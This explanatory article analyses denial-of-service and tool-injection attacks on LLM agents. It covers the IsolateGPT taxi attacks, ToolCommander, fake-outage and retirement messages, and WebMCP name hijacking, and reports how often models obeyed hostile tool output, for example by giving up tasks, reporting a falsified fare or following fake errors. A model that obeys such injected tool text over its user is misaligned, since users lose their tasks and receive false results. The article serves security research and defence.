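# How a malicious or faulty tool can stop an LLM agent from completing its tasks

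## How an agent's tools come to depend on one another

A large language model (LLM) produces only text, so it needs a program to act on what it writes before it can book a flight or repair a file. An LLM agent combines the two. The program runs the model in a loop, in which the model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again until it judges the task done. The actions are calls to tools, which are functions such as "search the calendar" or "send an email". Many tools come from third parties, and one agent may use tools from several unrelated suppliers.

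Any of those tools can stop the agent from finishing its work, either because the supplier intended it or because the code is bad. Security engineers call the deliberate case denial of service, an attack that keeps a system from doing its job in acceptable time or at acceptable cost. A broken weather tool can disrupt more than weather forecasts, because the same model uses all the tools and reads what each one returns.

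### One task, three tools

Suppose a user types, "Find the date of the team picnic, check the forecast for that day, and email the team about whether to bring umbrellas." The agent has a calendar tool, a weather tool and an email tool, each from a different supplier. If all goes well, the model runs four times.

| Model call | What the model reads | What the model produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, the definitions of all three tools, the user's request | A call to the calendar tool with the search word "picnic" |
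| 2 | All of the above, its own first call, and the calendar result: Saturday 17 October, Riverside Park, eleven guests with addresses | A call to the weather tool with the place and date |
| 3 | All of the above, its second call, and the forecast: rain from noon | A call to the email tool with the addresses and a message |
| 4 | All of the above, its third call, and the confirmation that the message went out | A plain answer to the user, with no tool call |

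The model doesn't run these tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model outputs a structured request, the surrounding program carries it out, and the program then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's reply and the tool's result. The loop continues as long as the model requests tools, and any other kind of reply ends it. That reply is usually a finished answer, but it can also be a refusal or a reply cut off by the limit on output length, so the loop can end before the email is sent.

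The middle column of the table shows the context, which is the text that the model reads at each step. It keeps growing, and it is the source of most of the trouble. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025), a study of how different models hold up under attack inside agents, writes each step as a function: the model *m* takes the context *C*ₜ and returns an output *O*ₜ = *m*(*C*ₜ). A processing function then runs any tool calls and builds the next context. The paper treats the model as stateless, meaning that it keeps no information between steps except what the context contains. A sentence that enters the context at step 2 can therefore still affect step 40, but only if it has not dropped out of the context by then.

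All this rereading has a price. Model makers measure and bill text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. Let *S* be the length of the instructions and the request, *D* the length of the tool definitions, *a*ₖ the length of the model's *k*-th call and *r*ₖ the length of its result. Over *n* model calls, with one tool call after each except the last, the model reads

*n*(*S* + *D*) + Σ (*n* − *k*)(*a*ₖ + *r*ₖ)

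tokens, where the sum runs over *k* from 1 to *n* − 1. In the picnic task the model reads the calendar result three times. A calendar tool that returns 10,000 tokens where 100 would do thus adds 29,700 tokens to the task. (Providers often charge less for text that they have cached from an earlier call, so the bill may grow by less than the count.)

### What the model knows about a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting agent programs to outside tools. According to *Tools* (2026), a page of the current MCP specification, a tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. A supplier can also add an output schema and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves.

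A tool result is what a call returns: text, images, audio, links or sometimes structured data, along with a flag that marks an error. Under the specification, host programs should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. This is sensible, since a model that reads "the date must be in the future" can fix the date. But it also gives the tool's supplier another way to send text to the model.

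According to Anthropic, the model sees a tool's schema and its results but never its code. The model therefore has to judge the tool by the supplier's description and by whatever the tool returns.

### Host, client and server

The official overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the program that runs the agent, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. Each server is a supplier's program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's computer or the supplier's. The host creates one client for each server, and that client only maintains the connection to it.

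The host requests each server's list of tools and merges the lists into one registry, which it passes to the model. When the model picks a tool, the host routes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

One of the stated principles of the Model Context Protocol is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. This protects secrets, because the weather server receives only the information about the picnic that the model puts into the arguments of a call. Although the weather server cannot read the calendar's output, its own output goes into the same context, and the model reads the two together. The protocol leaves the management of that context to the host.

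The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes tools depend even more on the model's context. *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the removal of sessions. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, now returns an identifier as ordinary text, and the model must copy that identifier into its next call. The server still stores the basket, but the model can only retrieve it using an identifier kept in a context to which every other supplier's tools add text.

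### What the tools share

The tools first share the model's context, which has a maximum length. Tool definitions use some of it before work begins. OpenAI's *Function calling* notes that definitions count against the limit and that OpenAI bills them as input. It recommends, as a soft suggestion, fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Tool results use up the rest. According to OpenAI's API reference, a request whose input exceeds the limit fails with an error by default; the alternative is to drop the oldest items of the conversation. Suppose the weather tool returns an enormous document. Either the third model call fails and the agent never calls the email tool, or the host cuts the beginning of the conversation, which contains the user's request and the guests' addresses.

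The tools also depend on one another because one tool's output can affect whether the model calls another. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, by default, the model decides on each turn whether to call a tool or answer directly. It bases that decision on everything in the context. If the forecast includes a statement that the email service is down, the model may apologise to the user and stop without calling the email tool, even though that tool works. Bazinska and colleagues define an LLM vulnerability as a case where an attacker with partial control over the context can change the model's output or the course of the agent's run. Connecting any tool gives its supplier this partial control.

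The false sentence about email also stays in the session history after the picnic task is over. If the user next asks the agent to write to the landlord, the model reads the sentence again, and the second task may fail even though it has nothing to do with the weather.

A slow or unresponsive tool can delay later steps even if it returns no misleading text. The third model call needs the forecast, so it cannot begin until the weather tool returns. If the tool never returns and the host has no timeout (a limit on how long it waits for one call), the task hangs. Running calls in parallel only partly helps. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a software kit in which tools that only read data can run at the same time, while tools that change something run one after another. The results go back to the model as a set, so a parallel batch takes as long as its slowest call.

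The same kit lets a developer cap the number of turns with tool calls and the money spent on a run, but it sets neither cap by default. Without a cap, a wasteful tool can keep adding to the bill for as long as the model complies with its requests. A capped run can still fail if that tool uses up the turns or money that the other tools need. For example, if the picnic task is capped at three tool turns, exactly the number it needs, and the weather tool requires a second call, the run ends before the email is sent.

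Finally, some tools run on local servers, which share a computer with the host. If one server fills the memory or occupies the processor, it slows down the host and every other local server. Engineers have long dealt with this by running programs in separate processes with limited resources. Separate processes don't protect the model's context, though, because the host has to add a tool's text to the context for the tool to be useful.

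### Whose failure it is

Availability means that a system completes, in acceptable time and at acceptable cost, any task that it has the means to complete. If the weather service is down, the agent has no means of getting a forecast, and that is the weather tool's own failure. But the agent can still find the date and email the team that no forecast is available. If that email is never sent, isn't sent until Sunday, or costs forty dollars in tokens, the weather tool has harmed the use of the other tools, which is a cross-tool effect.

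The cross-tool effect can be separated from the loss of the suspect tool itself by comparing the run with another in which that tool is missing or returns a short, accurate error message. Any additional loss to the user in the original run is the cross-tool effect. Tasks that don't need the suspect tool give the clearest evidence. The comparison doesn't help much when the task depends on that tool, since a user who wants only a forecast gets nothing whether the forecast tool is missing or faulty.

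Published lists of threats to agents include availability, but mostly as excess consumption. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts threats to MCP systems into 38 categories. Number 33 is "Resource Exhaustion / Denial of Wallet", where "Denial of Wallet" refers to attacks that run up the victim's bill. It is the only category the paper maps to denial of service alone in STRIDE, an older scheme that divides security threats into six kinds. The entry covers endless loops of tool calls, repeated use of expensive services, very large outputs, floods of simultaneous requests and heavy database queries. Only one of its three scenarios starts with a malicious server, whose tool calls itself repeatedly with slightly different arguments. The other two start with a person typing a wasteful request.

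The remedies in the entry are quotas (fixed allowances for a session or user), automatic cut-offs for repetitive calls, suspension of sessions that go over budget, timeouts and rate limits. These all limit resource use, and a single short message that leads the model to give up uses almost no resources, so they would not catch it.

Bazinska and colleagues' categories could more easily include that case, because denial of service is one of their six attack objectives and they count tool definitions among the places where an attacker can put text. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also lists denial of service, privacy leaks and impersonation among the risks when agents from different organisations work together.

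### What the attacker controls

The attacker is the supplier of one tool, or someone who has taken over that supplier's account or server. The attacker writes the tool's name, description, schema and code, and through the code controls what each call returns and how long it takes. The attacker does not control the model, the host, the user's request or the other tools. Nothing forces the code to match the description or to behave the same way from one day to the next. Shen and colleagues point out that the protocol does not validate the description, which is free text, and that the input schema's own description fields can also carry arbitrary text.

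Getting such a tool installed is not especially hard, and Shen and colleagues describe several ways to do it. An attacker can register a server under a name very similar to a popular one, in a registry that does not check who is registering. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can push a bad update to everyone who uses the package. A tool can also be harmless when the user approves it and change afterwards, since MCP gives the client no built-in way to verify whether the tool's definition or code has changed since then. MCP also lets a server notify clients that its list of tools has changed, and the client then typically fetches the new list. This is useful because the available tools can change with the server's state and the user's permissions.

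A careless developer can cause all the same failures as an attacker. For example, a tool that returns a whole database table instead of one row fills the agent's context.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure is the task completion rate, the share of tasks that the agent finishes correctly, which researchers can compare between runs with and without the bad tool. But this rate is still 100% if the agent sends the picnic email correctly after 300 calls to the weather tool, so researchers should also report the delay, the number of tokens and the number of calls, each as a multiple of its value in a clean run. They can also measure the throughput of other jobs, meaning how many tasks per hour other users complete on the same machine or model service during the attack.

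Failure rates need a careful look at the denominator. Suppose an agent with a bad tool installed works through 100 tasks, calls the tool in 20 of them, and fails 18 of those 20 because of it. Counted over the runs in which the agent called the tool, the attack succeeds 90% of the time. Counted over all runs, it succeeds 18% of the time. In general, if *q* is the share of runs in which the agent calls the tool, *s* the share of those runs that fail because of it, and *u* the share of the remaining runs that fail because of it anyway, then the overall risk is

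*R* = *qs* + (1 − *q*)*u*.

For a tool that does harm only when the agent calls it, *u* is zero and *R* is *qs*, which is smaller than *s* unless the agent calls the tool every time. Reporting *s* is reasonable because it isolates what happens once the attack has reached the model, but a user who wants to know how likely a task is to fail needs *R*.

The term *u* is included because some tool definitions do harm just by being in the context, and counting only runs in which the tool is called would miss that harm. The value of *q* depends on how many other tools do the same job. An attacker can also raise it by wording a description so that the model picks the tool more often, which MCP-38 lists separately as preference manipulation. A 90% failure rate from a test with a single weather tool is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent that can choose among five will fail.

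## A tool's message that ends the task: the attack on IsolateGPT

One short message from a tool can end a task, even in a system that runs every tool in a separate process. IsolateGPT is one such system, a research prototype meant to protect an agent's tools from one another. Wu, Roesner and colleagues presented it in *ISOLATEGPT* (2024), and Li, Mallick and colleagues attacked it in *ACE* (2025), using two imaginary taxi services. Both papers call tools "apps".

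### How IsolateGPT separates tools

Wu and colleagues based their solution to the shared context on web browsers, which run different websites in separate processes so that a bad site can't reach the others. IsolateGPT has a central hub and one "spoke" for each tool.

The hub, which receives the user's request, contains a planner, a memory of earlier conversations and an operator. The planner is an LLM that reads the request and the descriptions of the installed tools, then picks which tools to use. The operator is ordinary code that passes messages along by fixed rules. Wu and colleagues kept LLMs out of the operator because it handles text from untrusted tools, and an LLM might follow instructions in that text.

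Each spoke holds a tool along with its own LLM, memory and operator. The operating system limits which system calls the spoke's process can make and how much processor time and memory it can use. Spokes can't exchange messages directly. A spoke that needs another tool sends a request through the hub in a declared format, and the user has to approve the exchange. The user can also approve all exchanges between two particular tools for a session, or permanently.

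Under this scheme, neither taxi tool should see the other's fare, but something has to read both to compare them. Wu and colleagues use an extra spoke that has an LLM but no tool. It requests a fare from each taxi spoke and combines the replies. Li and colleagues instead describe an "execution manager" in the hub, with its own LLM, which chooses the tools one at a time in the usual agent loop. Wu and colleagues' paper has no component of that name. In both descriptions, though, a single LLM reads the results of both taxi tools, which is what matters for the attack.

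### What the isolation prevented and what it cost

Wu and colleagues wanted to stop a malicious tool from stealing data or controlling the LLM or other tools. They accepted that a malicious email might compromise an email tool, but aimed to confine the damage to that tool.

The researchers tested the design on 1,598 attacks, mostly from InjecAgent, a public collection of cases in which a tool's result contains hostile instructions. Against VanillaGPT, a version of the system without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% reached a request for the user's permission, and every request carried a warning. This is a clear improvement, although a user could still ignore the warning and grant permission.

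These figures are weak evidence about availability, though, because the attacks tried to misuse other tools or steal data. The hub detected suspicious requests by comparing them with its own plan. A message that only persuades the LLM to stop doesn't request another tool, so the hub has no request to compare.

Wu and colleagues also ran a smaller test with two taxi tools, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride carried an instruction to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare, and the LLM in VanillaGPT followed it. In IsolateGPT the instruction affected only Quick Ride's spoke, and the user saw both fares unaltered.

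In the paper's main overhead result, isolation added less than 30% to the response time for 78 of 103 requests (75.73%). Of the 103, 42 used no tools. The averages for each kind of request are less favorable.

| Kind of request | Requests | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One tool | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
| Several tools | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
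| Several tools working together | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

Isolation roughly doubled the time for requests with several tools, which are the ones that need it most. Wu and colleagues also compared monetary costs on a tenth of the requests and put the increase at 1.85×. The test granted all permissions automatically, so the times leave out any wait for a person to approve them. But the prototype started every spoke afresh for each request, and a system in regular use would avoid some of that delay.

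### One warning and no fares

Li and colleagues reused the taxi services, again with QuickRide as the malicious one. (One sentence in their paper names MetroHail as the altered tool, but the setup and the figure both make it QuickRide.) They call the attack Execution Flow Disruption, and it has five steps:

1. The user asks for the fare from Main Street to Elm Avenue.
2. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions and works out a detailed plan. IsolateGPT discards the details and keeps only a list of the tools it may call, QuickRide and MetroHail.
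3. The execution manager's LLM chooses QuickRide first, and the system starts QuickRide's spoke with the two addresses.
4. Instead of a fare, QuickRide returns a warning that all fare-calculating tools are serving a criminal purpose.
5. The LLM reads the warning and ends the task with an apology about a technical error.

MetroHail was working and was on the list, but the system never called it. Li and colleagues expected the user to get MetroHail's fare and a note that QuickRide had misbehaved, but the user got neither. The apology didn't identify the tool at fault, so the user couldn't tell which one to remove, and a second attempt could easily end the same way.

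The loss of MetroHail's fare is a cross-tool effect, because the agent should have shown that fare even if QuickRide had been missing. The attack used one call and one line of text, too little to exceed any quota.

The order of the calls probably mattered. If the LLM had called MetroHail first, a valid fare would already have been in its context when the warning arrived, and it might have reported that fare. But a tool called later can still change the fare the LLM reports. In a second attack, Execution Manager Hijack, MetroHail ran first and returned a normal fare. QuickRide then returned instructions to report a higher fare for MetroHail. QuickRide's spoke passed these instructions on word for word, and the execution manager's LLM gave the user the false fare.

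IsolateGPT had stopped almost the same fraud in Wu and colleagues' own test, where the instruction had no effect outside Quick Ride's spoke. In this attack, the instruction left the spoke as the tool's answer.

### Why separate processes did not help

A process boundary limits what a program can reach, such as another program's memory or files. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) includes a test in which one skill (another word for a tool) reads a private log file belonging to another, and argues that proper process isolation would stop attacks of this class. It doesn't stop QuickRide's attack, because QuickRide only returned text when the system asked for it, as tools are supposed to do. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) likewise argues that sandboxing the code agents run does not by itself prevent an attack that stays within what the sandbox permits.

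The operators didn't cause the failure either, because they aren't LLMs and the warning couldn't influence them. But the system still delivered the warning to an LLM that it could influence. According to Li and colleagues, IsolateGPT put the raw result into that LLM's context without checking it, and the same LLM then decided what to do next.

The attack depended on both these design choices. If the system had accepted only a number from QuickRide, it would have rejected the warning. If ordinary code had called both tools before an LLM read either result, the system would at least have obtained MetroHail's fare, although an LLM writing the final answer could still have left it out. ACE, the defence that Li and colleagues propose, fixes the plan in advance and treats results only as data.

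Wu and colleagues' design includes two checks that might have helped. Tools must declare the type of data in their replies, and the operators can automatically validate simple types such as whole numbers and dates. But the tool's supplier declares the type, and free text is allowed. Wu and colleagues assume that an app store reviews these declarations, yet their threat model includes attackers who trick users into installing tools from outside the store.

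The other check is the user's approval of messages between spokes. A user who saw QuickRide's warning might refuse to pass it on, but might also believe it. A user who had given permanent permission would not see it. Li and colleagues object that so many approval requests tire users out, and Wu and colleagues offer permanent permission as the remedy.

In their conference talk on *IsolateGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2025) argued that most earlier work had tried to make LLMs more robust, which was not foolproof, and that established principles of systems security could help. That seems right, but their design still needs a robust LLM at the point where it brings the two fares together.

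Commercial products can have even less separation. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the apps in ChatGPT share one context, with no way to tell which app supplied a piece of text. The paper also explains that this arrangement is appealing because the LLM can see the output of both a hotel app and a rewards app, so a user can ask it to compare their prices.

### A description that removes a rival

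QuickRide's supplier can also exclude MetroHail before any tool runs, in an attack that Li and colleagues call Planner Manipulation. Both tools' descriptions present them as fare calculators, but QuickRide's also includes an instruction for the planner to leave MetroHail out. The planner's LLM reads the two descriptions together and follows the instruction.

For that request, the system may call only the tools on the planner's list, so the execution manager can't bring MetroHail back later. The user sees QuickRide's fare and gets no sign that the system has dropped MetroHail.

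Li and colleagues class this as an attack on the plan's integrity (its correctness) rather than on availability, because the user still gets an answer. The difference between the two is small, though. The user asked for a comparison and got only half of it, and if the excluded tool had been the only one able to carry out a necessary step, the same trick would have made the whole task fail.

The malicious tool doesn't have to be relevant to the request. In a talk on *ACE*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave the example of a user who asks an agent to email a file, and a mathematics tool whose description leads the LLM to delete the user's files instead.

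Wu and colleagues never claimed to withstand malicious descriptions at this stage, and they describe the hub as working from vetted ones. Planner Manipulation depends on that vetting failing, but Execution Flow Disruption works even if the vetting is perfect.

### Four goals and two kinds of attacker

Li and colleagues use this distinction in their threat model. The attacker controls one or more installed tools and wants to affect other tools or the LLM. In the weak version of the threat model, the system can trust each tool's name, description and schema, but the tool's code and results may be malicious. In the strong version, the system can trust nothing about the tool.

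They consider four attacker goals. The first is to corrupt the plan, for example by promoting one tool or excluding another. The second is to corrupt the execution, so that a harmless tool receives bad data or the user receives a false result. The third is to leak private data during execution. The fourth, an "availability breakdown", is to interrupt execution so that a request fails even though the system has suitable tools for it. The taxi case fits this definition well, but the definition excludes a task that finishes correctly after an hour or at fifty times the normal price.

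Li and colleagues use these categories to compare IsolateGPT with ACE and f-Secure, a 2024 defence in which an LLM plans from trusted inputs, and ordinary code handles the tools' results.

| What the design protects | IsolateGPT, weak / strong attacker | f-Secure, weak / strong attacker | ACE, weak / strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the plan | Yes / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
| Integrity of execution | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
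| Availability during execution | No / No | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |
| Privacy during execution | Left to the user / Left to the user | No / No | Yes / Yes |

The entries are judgements about the designs, not measured rates, and the people who made them also designed ACE. For IsolateGPT, though, the demonstrations support the entries that record failures. The availability row is the most informative because IsolateGPT fails there even against the weak attacker. QuickRide could have ended the task with its result even if its description had been honest.

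### Would anyone notice an attack on planning?

An attacker could also try to stop the system from producing any plan at all. Li and colleagues set this case aside, saying it "would be easily detected". Their claim has some merit, because the user would see a failure straight away, before the agent had sent an email or spent any money. If the description broke every plan, the user could also find the tool responsible quite quickly by switching tools off. If one of 30 tools is responsible, switching off half of the remaining candidates each time finds it in at most five rounds.

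Still, the argument is fairly weak. If an obvious failure is a reason to ignore attacks on planning, it should also be a reason to ignore Execution Flow Disruption. The user in the taxi case noticed a failure at once too, but Li and colleagues rightly treated that as a serious attack and complained that the error message did not reveal its source.

A failure is also much easier to notice than to explain. If a tool's description breaks only one plan in five, the user might well blame an unreliable model. Testing would be slow, since all ten runs in a test would still succeed about 11% of the time with the bad tool installed. An attack can also avoid an outright planning failure by excluding the one tool that a task needs, as in Planner Manipulation. The planner might then report that no suitable tool exists, and the user would have little reason to suspect another installed tool.

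Detecting an attack doesn't complete the task that it stopped. An agent that works overnight may fail at every job until somebody checks on it in the morning. It would be safer to count attacks on planning as availability attacks and measure how easy they are to detect.

### How much the demonstrations prove

The conference version of *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) states that all three attacks ran on IsolateGPT's public code and that the figures show output from the attacked system. This is good evidence that the attacks are possible. Wu and colleagues had written that their architecture eliminates such interference between tools "by design", and one working attack is enough to refute that claim.

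Li and colleagues give worked examples of attacks on IsolateGPT but no success rates over many tasks, which isn't enough to estimate the risk. A successful example could come from an attack that works every time or from one that works once in twenty tries. In the instructions for repeating their own case studies, Wu and colleagues warn that attacks sometimes fail by chance and advise running them again. In their larger test, about four in five attacks failed even without isolation, which they attribute to the LLM recognising the hostile instructions.

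The taxi example also has only two tools, and the malicious one runs first. With more taxi tools, the LLM might get several fares before it reached QuickRide.

The example also doesn't show how a current model would behave, because Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A better model might ignore the warning, since it isn't a taxi tool's role to judge its competitors, and carry on to MetroHail. But the warning works by making it seem wrong to continue, so a model with more training to avoid assisting crime might stop more readily. To find out, researchers would have to run the attack many times on several models, varying the order of the tools, and count how often the user still gets MetroHail's fare.

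Despite the attacks, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, still describes IsolateGPT as it was originally presented, as a defence against app compromise, data theft and unintended system changes, with less than 30% overhead on most requests. A developer who chose it based on that description would get real protection for files and private data, but a single message from a tool could still end a whole task.

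## A tool that reports its rivals as broken: ToolCommander

QuickRide could end the taxi task because the agent had only two taxi tools and called QuickRide first. On a public platform with thousands of tools, an agent would never call most of the malicious ones. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) presents ToolCommander, an attack built for this harder situation. The attacker gets a malicious tool presented to the model, then uses the tool's output to report that other tools are unavailable. The model either gives up or calls a tool that the attacker prefers.

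### How the attack reaches the model

An agent can't fit thousands of tool definitions into its context, so a search program called a retriever selects a few for each request. It converts the request and each tool definition into a list of numbers, then passes the model the tools whose lists are closest to the request's. The attack therefore works only if the retriever selects the malicious tool, the model calls it, and the model acts on what it returns.

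Wang and colleagues considered two ways to get a tool onto the short list. A "white-box" attacker, who knows the retriever's internal parameters, adds a string of characters to the tool's description and uses an optimisation program to adjust the string until the tool's definition closely matches the requests the attacker wants to catch. A "black-box" attacker, who sees only what the retriever returns, pastes likely requests into the description.

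The tool's description presents it as an official part of the agent system that the model must use first, so that the model will call it. The tool then returns a message that every tool except the one the attacker wants used is unavailable, with an order to end the task if that one isn't on the list. Because the message combines a false report with an order, the experiment can't show how well the false report would work alone.

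The attacker also needs to know what users ask for. In the first stage, ToolCommander injects tools that require the user's request as an argument. The attacker then uses the collected requests to write the second-stage tool descriptions. In the best case, the first-stage tools captured 91.67% of requests that the attacker had not seen before.

### What a competitor gains

Wang and colleagues give a commercial motive for the attack. A company that sells an email-checking tool on a platform where several other companies sell the same kind of tool could inject a second tool that steers the model towards its own. The email-checking tool itself would be unchanged, so anyone who inspected it would find nothing wrong.

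The steering works when the retriever shortlists both the product and the injected tool. When the product is missing, the injected tool makes the model abandon the rivals instead. Wang and colleagues write that this forces the model to rely on the favoured product, but the model can't call a product that isn't on its list. The company gets no sale when this happens, though it may benefit later if developers conclude that its rivals are unreliable.

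Suppliers already have good reason to care how models read tool descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) notes that search engines auction advertising positions, and finds no equivalent in tool registries. It also cites an earlier experiment in which edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it over ten times more often. *Toolflation* (2026) simulates a market in which all tools cost the same and buying agents can't see the seller's name, so sellers can compete only through their descriptions.

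Besides praising its own tool, a supplier can interfere with its rivals' tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui et al., 2025) describes malicious tools that claim to prepare or check the input of a popular tool, so that the agent runs them just before or after it. The same method can keep a competitor's tool from running at all. In tests of 66 real tools, such an attack could enter the workflow of at least 75%. That figure counts entry into the workflow, and blocking a rival is only one of the things an attacker could do from there.

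### What Wang and colleagues measured

Wang and colleagues used ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 real APIs (functions that a program can call over the internet) and over 10,000 requests. They selected requests containing the words "YouTube", "email" or "stock", and used 40% of them to build the malicious tools and the other 60% to test those tools. They tried three models (GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) with two retrievers, one trained for ToolBench and a general one called Contriever.

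Their denial-of-service rate is

*N*(DoS) / *N*(attempts).

A request counts as an attempt only if the model called the malicious tool and the retriever had not returned the attacker's preferred tool. *N*(DoS) is the number of attempts in which the attack succeeded.

In the stolen-query test, the attacker built the tools from the original requests plus those captured in the first stage. The white-box attack produced these rates:

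| Keyword and retriever | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, ToolBench | 100% | 41.18% | 100% |
| YouTube, Contriever | 100% | 31.82% | 100% |
| Email, ToolBench | 100% | 34.62% | 71.43% |
| Email, Contriever | 100% | 41.03% | 93.33% |
| Stock, ToolBench | 100% | 6.67% | 88.00% |
| Stock, Contriever | 98.75% | 10% | 85.71% |

Once GPT-4o mini had called the tool, it almost always gave up. Llama 3 gave up much less often, but according to Wang and colleagues, it tended to follow the message by calling the favoured tool instead. That tool wasn't on the list in these cases, so some runs counted as failed attacks may also have ended badly for the user.

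The rates fell sharply when the attacker couldn't see inside the retriever. On new requests with the ToolBench retriever, GPT-4o mini had a denial-of-service rate of 0% for YouTube, 5.56% for email and 27.78% for stock, compared with 100% for all three in the white-box attack. The model also called the tool less often, for 5% to 26% of requests. It makes sense that a cruder description would get fewer calls, but it's less clear why the model gave up so much less often after calling the tool, since the attacker's knowledge of the retriever affects only the description, not the message the tool returns. The samples are also tiny, with GPT-4o mini calling the tool for just one of the 19 YouTube requests.

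The black-box attack's one advantage is that it's harder to detect. Wang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. White-box definitions averaged 267.17, black-box definitions 16.35 and ordinary ones 12.88. A perplexity filter could easily catch white-box definitions but would have trouble catching black-box ones. The researchers also tried SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly swaps characters in the text. It cut GPT-4o mini's denial-of-service rate from 100% to 20.77% on the requests used to build the tools, but it also made legitimate tools harder to retrieve.

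### From attempts to requests

To turn these rates into a risk per request, take the white-box test on new YouTube requests, with the ToolBench retriever and Llama 3. The model called the malicious tool for 36.84% of requests, or 7 out of 19, and 35.56% of attempts succeeded. If every call was an attempt, the share of requests lost is

0.3684 × 0.3556 ≈ 0.131,

or about 13%, which comes to two or three of the 19 requests.

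The true share of successes by this measure must be lower, because some of the seven cases were not denial-of-service attempts. The retriever must have offered the favoured tool in those cases, since Wang and colleagues also report a success rate for steering the model to that tool in the same test.

But 13% is an upper limit only on the measured attack, and the total harm could be larger. The calculation leaves out any harm the malicious tool does when the model doesn't call it. Even then, the tool takes up a place on the short list, which could push out a tool that the task needs. The figure also applies only to requests about YouTube on a platform where this tool is installed.

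The same calculation gives GPT-4o mini an upper limit of 38.6% in the white-box test and at most about 5% for any keyword in the black-box test. The attacker's knowledge of the retriever mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

### Newer models

All three models are small and date from 2024, so these rates are now mostly of historical interest. Later experiments tested parts of the attack on better models.

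In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one type of malicious tool returns a fake error message telling the agent to carry out a harmful action before the tool will work. GPT-5 complied in 1.31% of cases, compared with 65.90% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 85.25% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Another type returns a message that it has been retired and directs the agent to a replacement, which then requests information it shouldn't have. This worked on GPT-5 in 75% of cases and on Claude 4 Sonnet in 87.50%. GPT-5 may have complied much more often with the second type because software suppliers really do retire tools and name successors, whereas there is no good reason for an error message to demand an unrelated action.

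Unlike the malicious tools in those tests, ToolCommander's makes false claims about its rivals rather than itself. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests a more similar attack, in which agents had to choose and install one of two software packages. The description of one package contained a single false claim about the other, such as that its developers had stopped working on it, and no instructions to the agent. In one example, the agent installed the package with the false claim even though the registry showed that its rival had a more recent update and 69 times as many weekly downloads.

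GPT-5.5 chose the attacker's package in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43. Across 13 other models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with rates from zero to almost 100%. Louck and colleagues conclude that resistance doesn't rise steadily with a model's size or recency. Developers therefore can't assume that an upgrade will solve the problem.

This is good evidence that a false claim can work without an order, which ToolCommander couldn't show. But the claim appears in a description, as in Planner Manipulation, and the agent still installs a package. Neither experiment measures how often a current model abandons a task because one tool reports that the others are down.

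### A tool that takes another's place

A supplier can also displace a rival by taking over its tool's name, without lying about the rival. The rival's server keeps working, but the agent's call goes to the supplier that took the name. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) traces the weakness to agent programs that don't tie a tool to the supplier the user intended.

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser. Many websites load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and the researchers assumed an attacker controls one of these scripts. In their "registration race", the script registers a malicious tool under the name of a legitimate one before the website does. Only the first registration takes effect, so the agent sees only the malicious version.

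GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called the replacement in every run but completed only 17% of the tasks. In the test closest to a normal run, the script added a neutral tool that no model called, and agents completed 81% of the tasks.

Each task was a chain of three calls. In the shopping task, for instance, the agent had to read the cart, apply a coupon and check out. According to Lee and colleagues, the runs tended to stall at the first step, because the malicious tool didn't return what the next step needed. If that tool replaces the one that reads the cart, the agent has nothing to apply the coupon to, and it doesn't get as far as using the coupon and checkout tools, even though they still work.

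A related attack removes a legitimate tool and registers a malicious one under its name. This worked every time when the swap happened before the agent's loop began, but never at the three later points tested. When the script instead left the real tools alone and added a tool described as a required extra step, agents called it in 59% of runs and still completed 81% of tasks.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the 17% is partly a result of how they wrote their malicious tool. An attacker stealing data would have the tool return a plausible cart so that the user noticed nothing, which would probably raise the completion rate. The version they tested would suit an attacker who wants the website's sales to fail.

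A better model doesn't help against this attack, because the real tool never reaches it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also called the replacement every time. Lee and colleagues recorded where each tool came from and rejected a second registration of the same name from a different source. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but that rate measures how often data reached the attacker, and they describe task completion only as comparable to the baseline. If the attacker registered first, the rule would reject the real tool unless the browser already had a record of which source owns the name.

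### When the outage is real

An agent can't ignore reports of outages, because tools do break. If the email service in the picnic task is down, the agent should tell the user instead of claiming to have sent the message.

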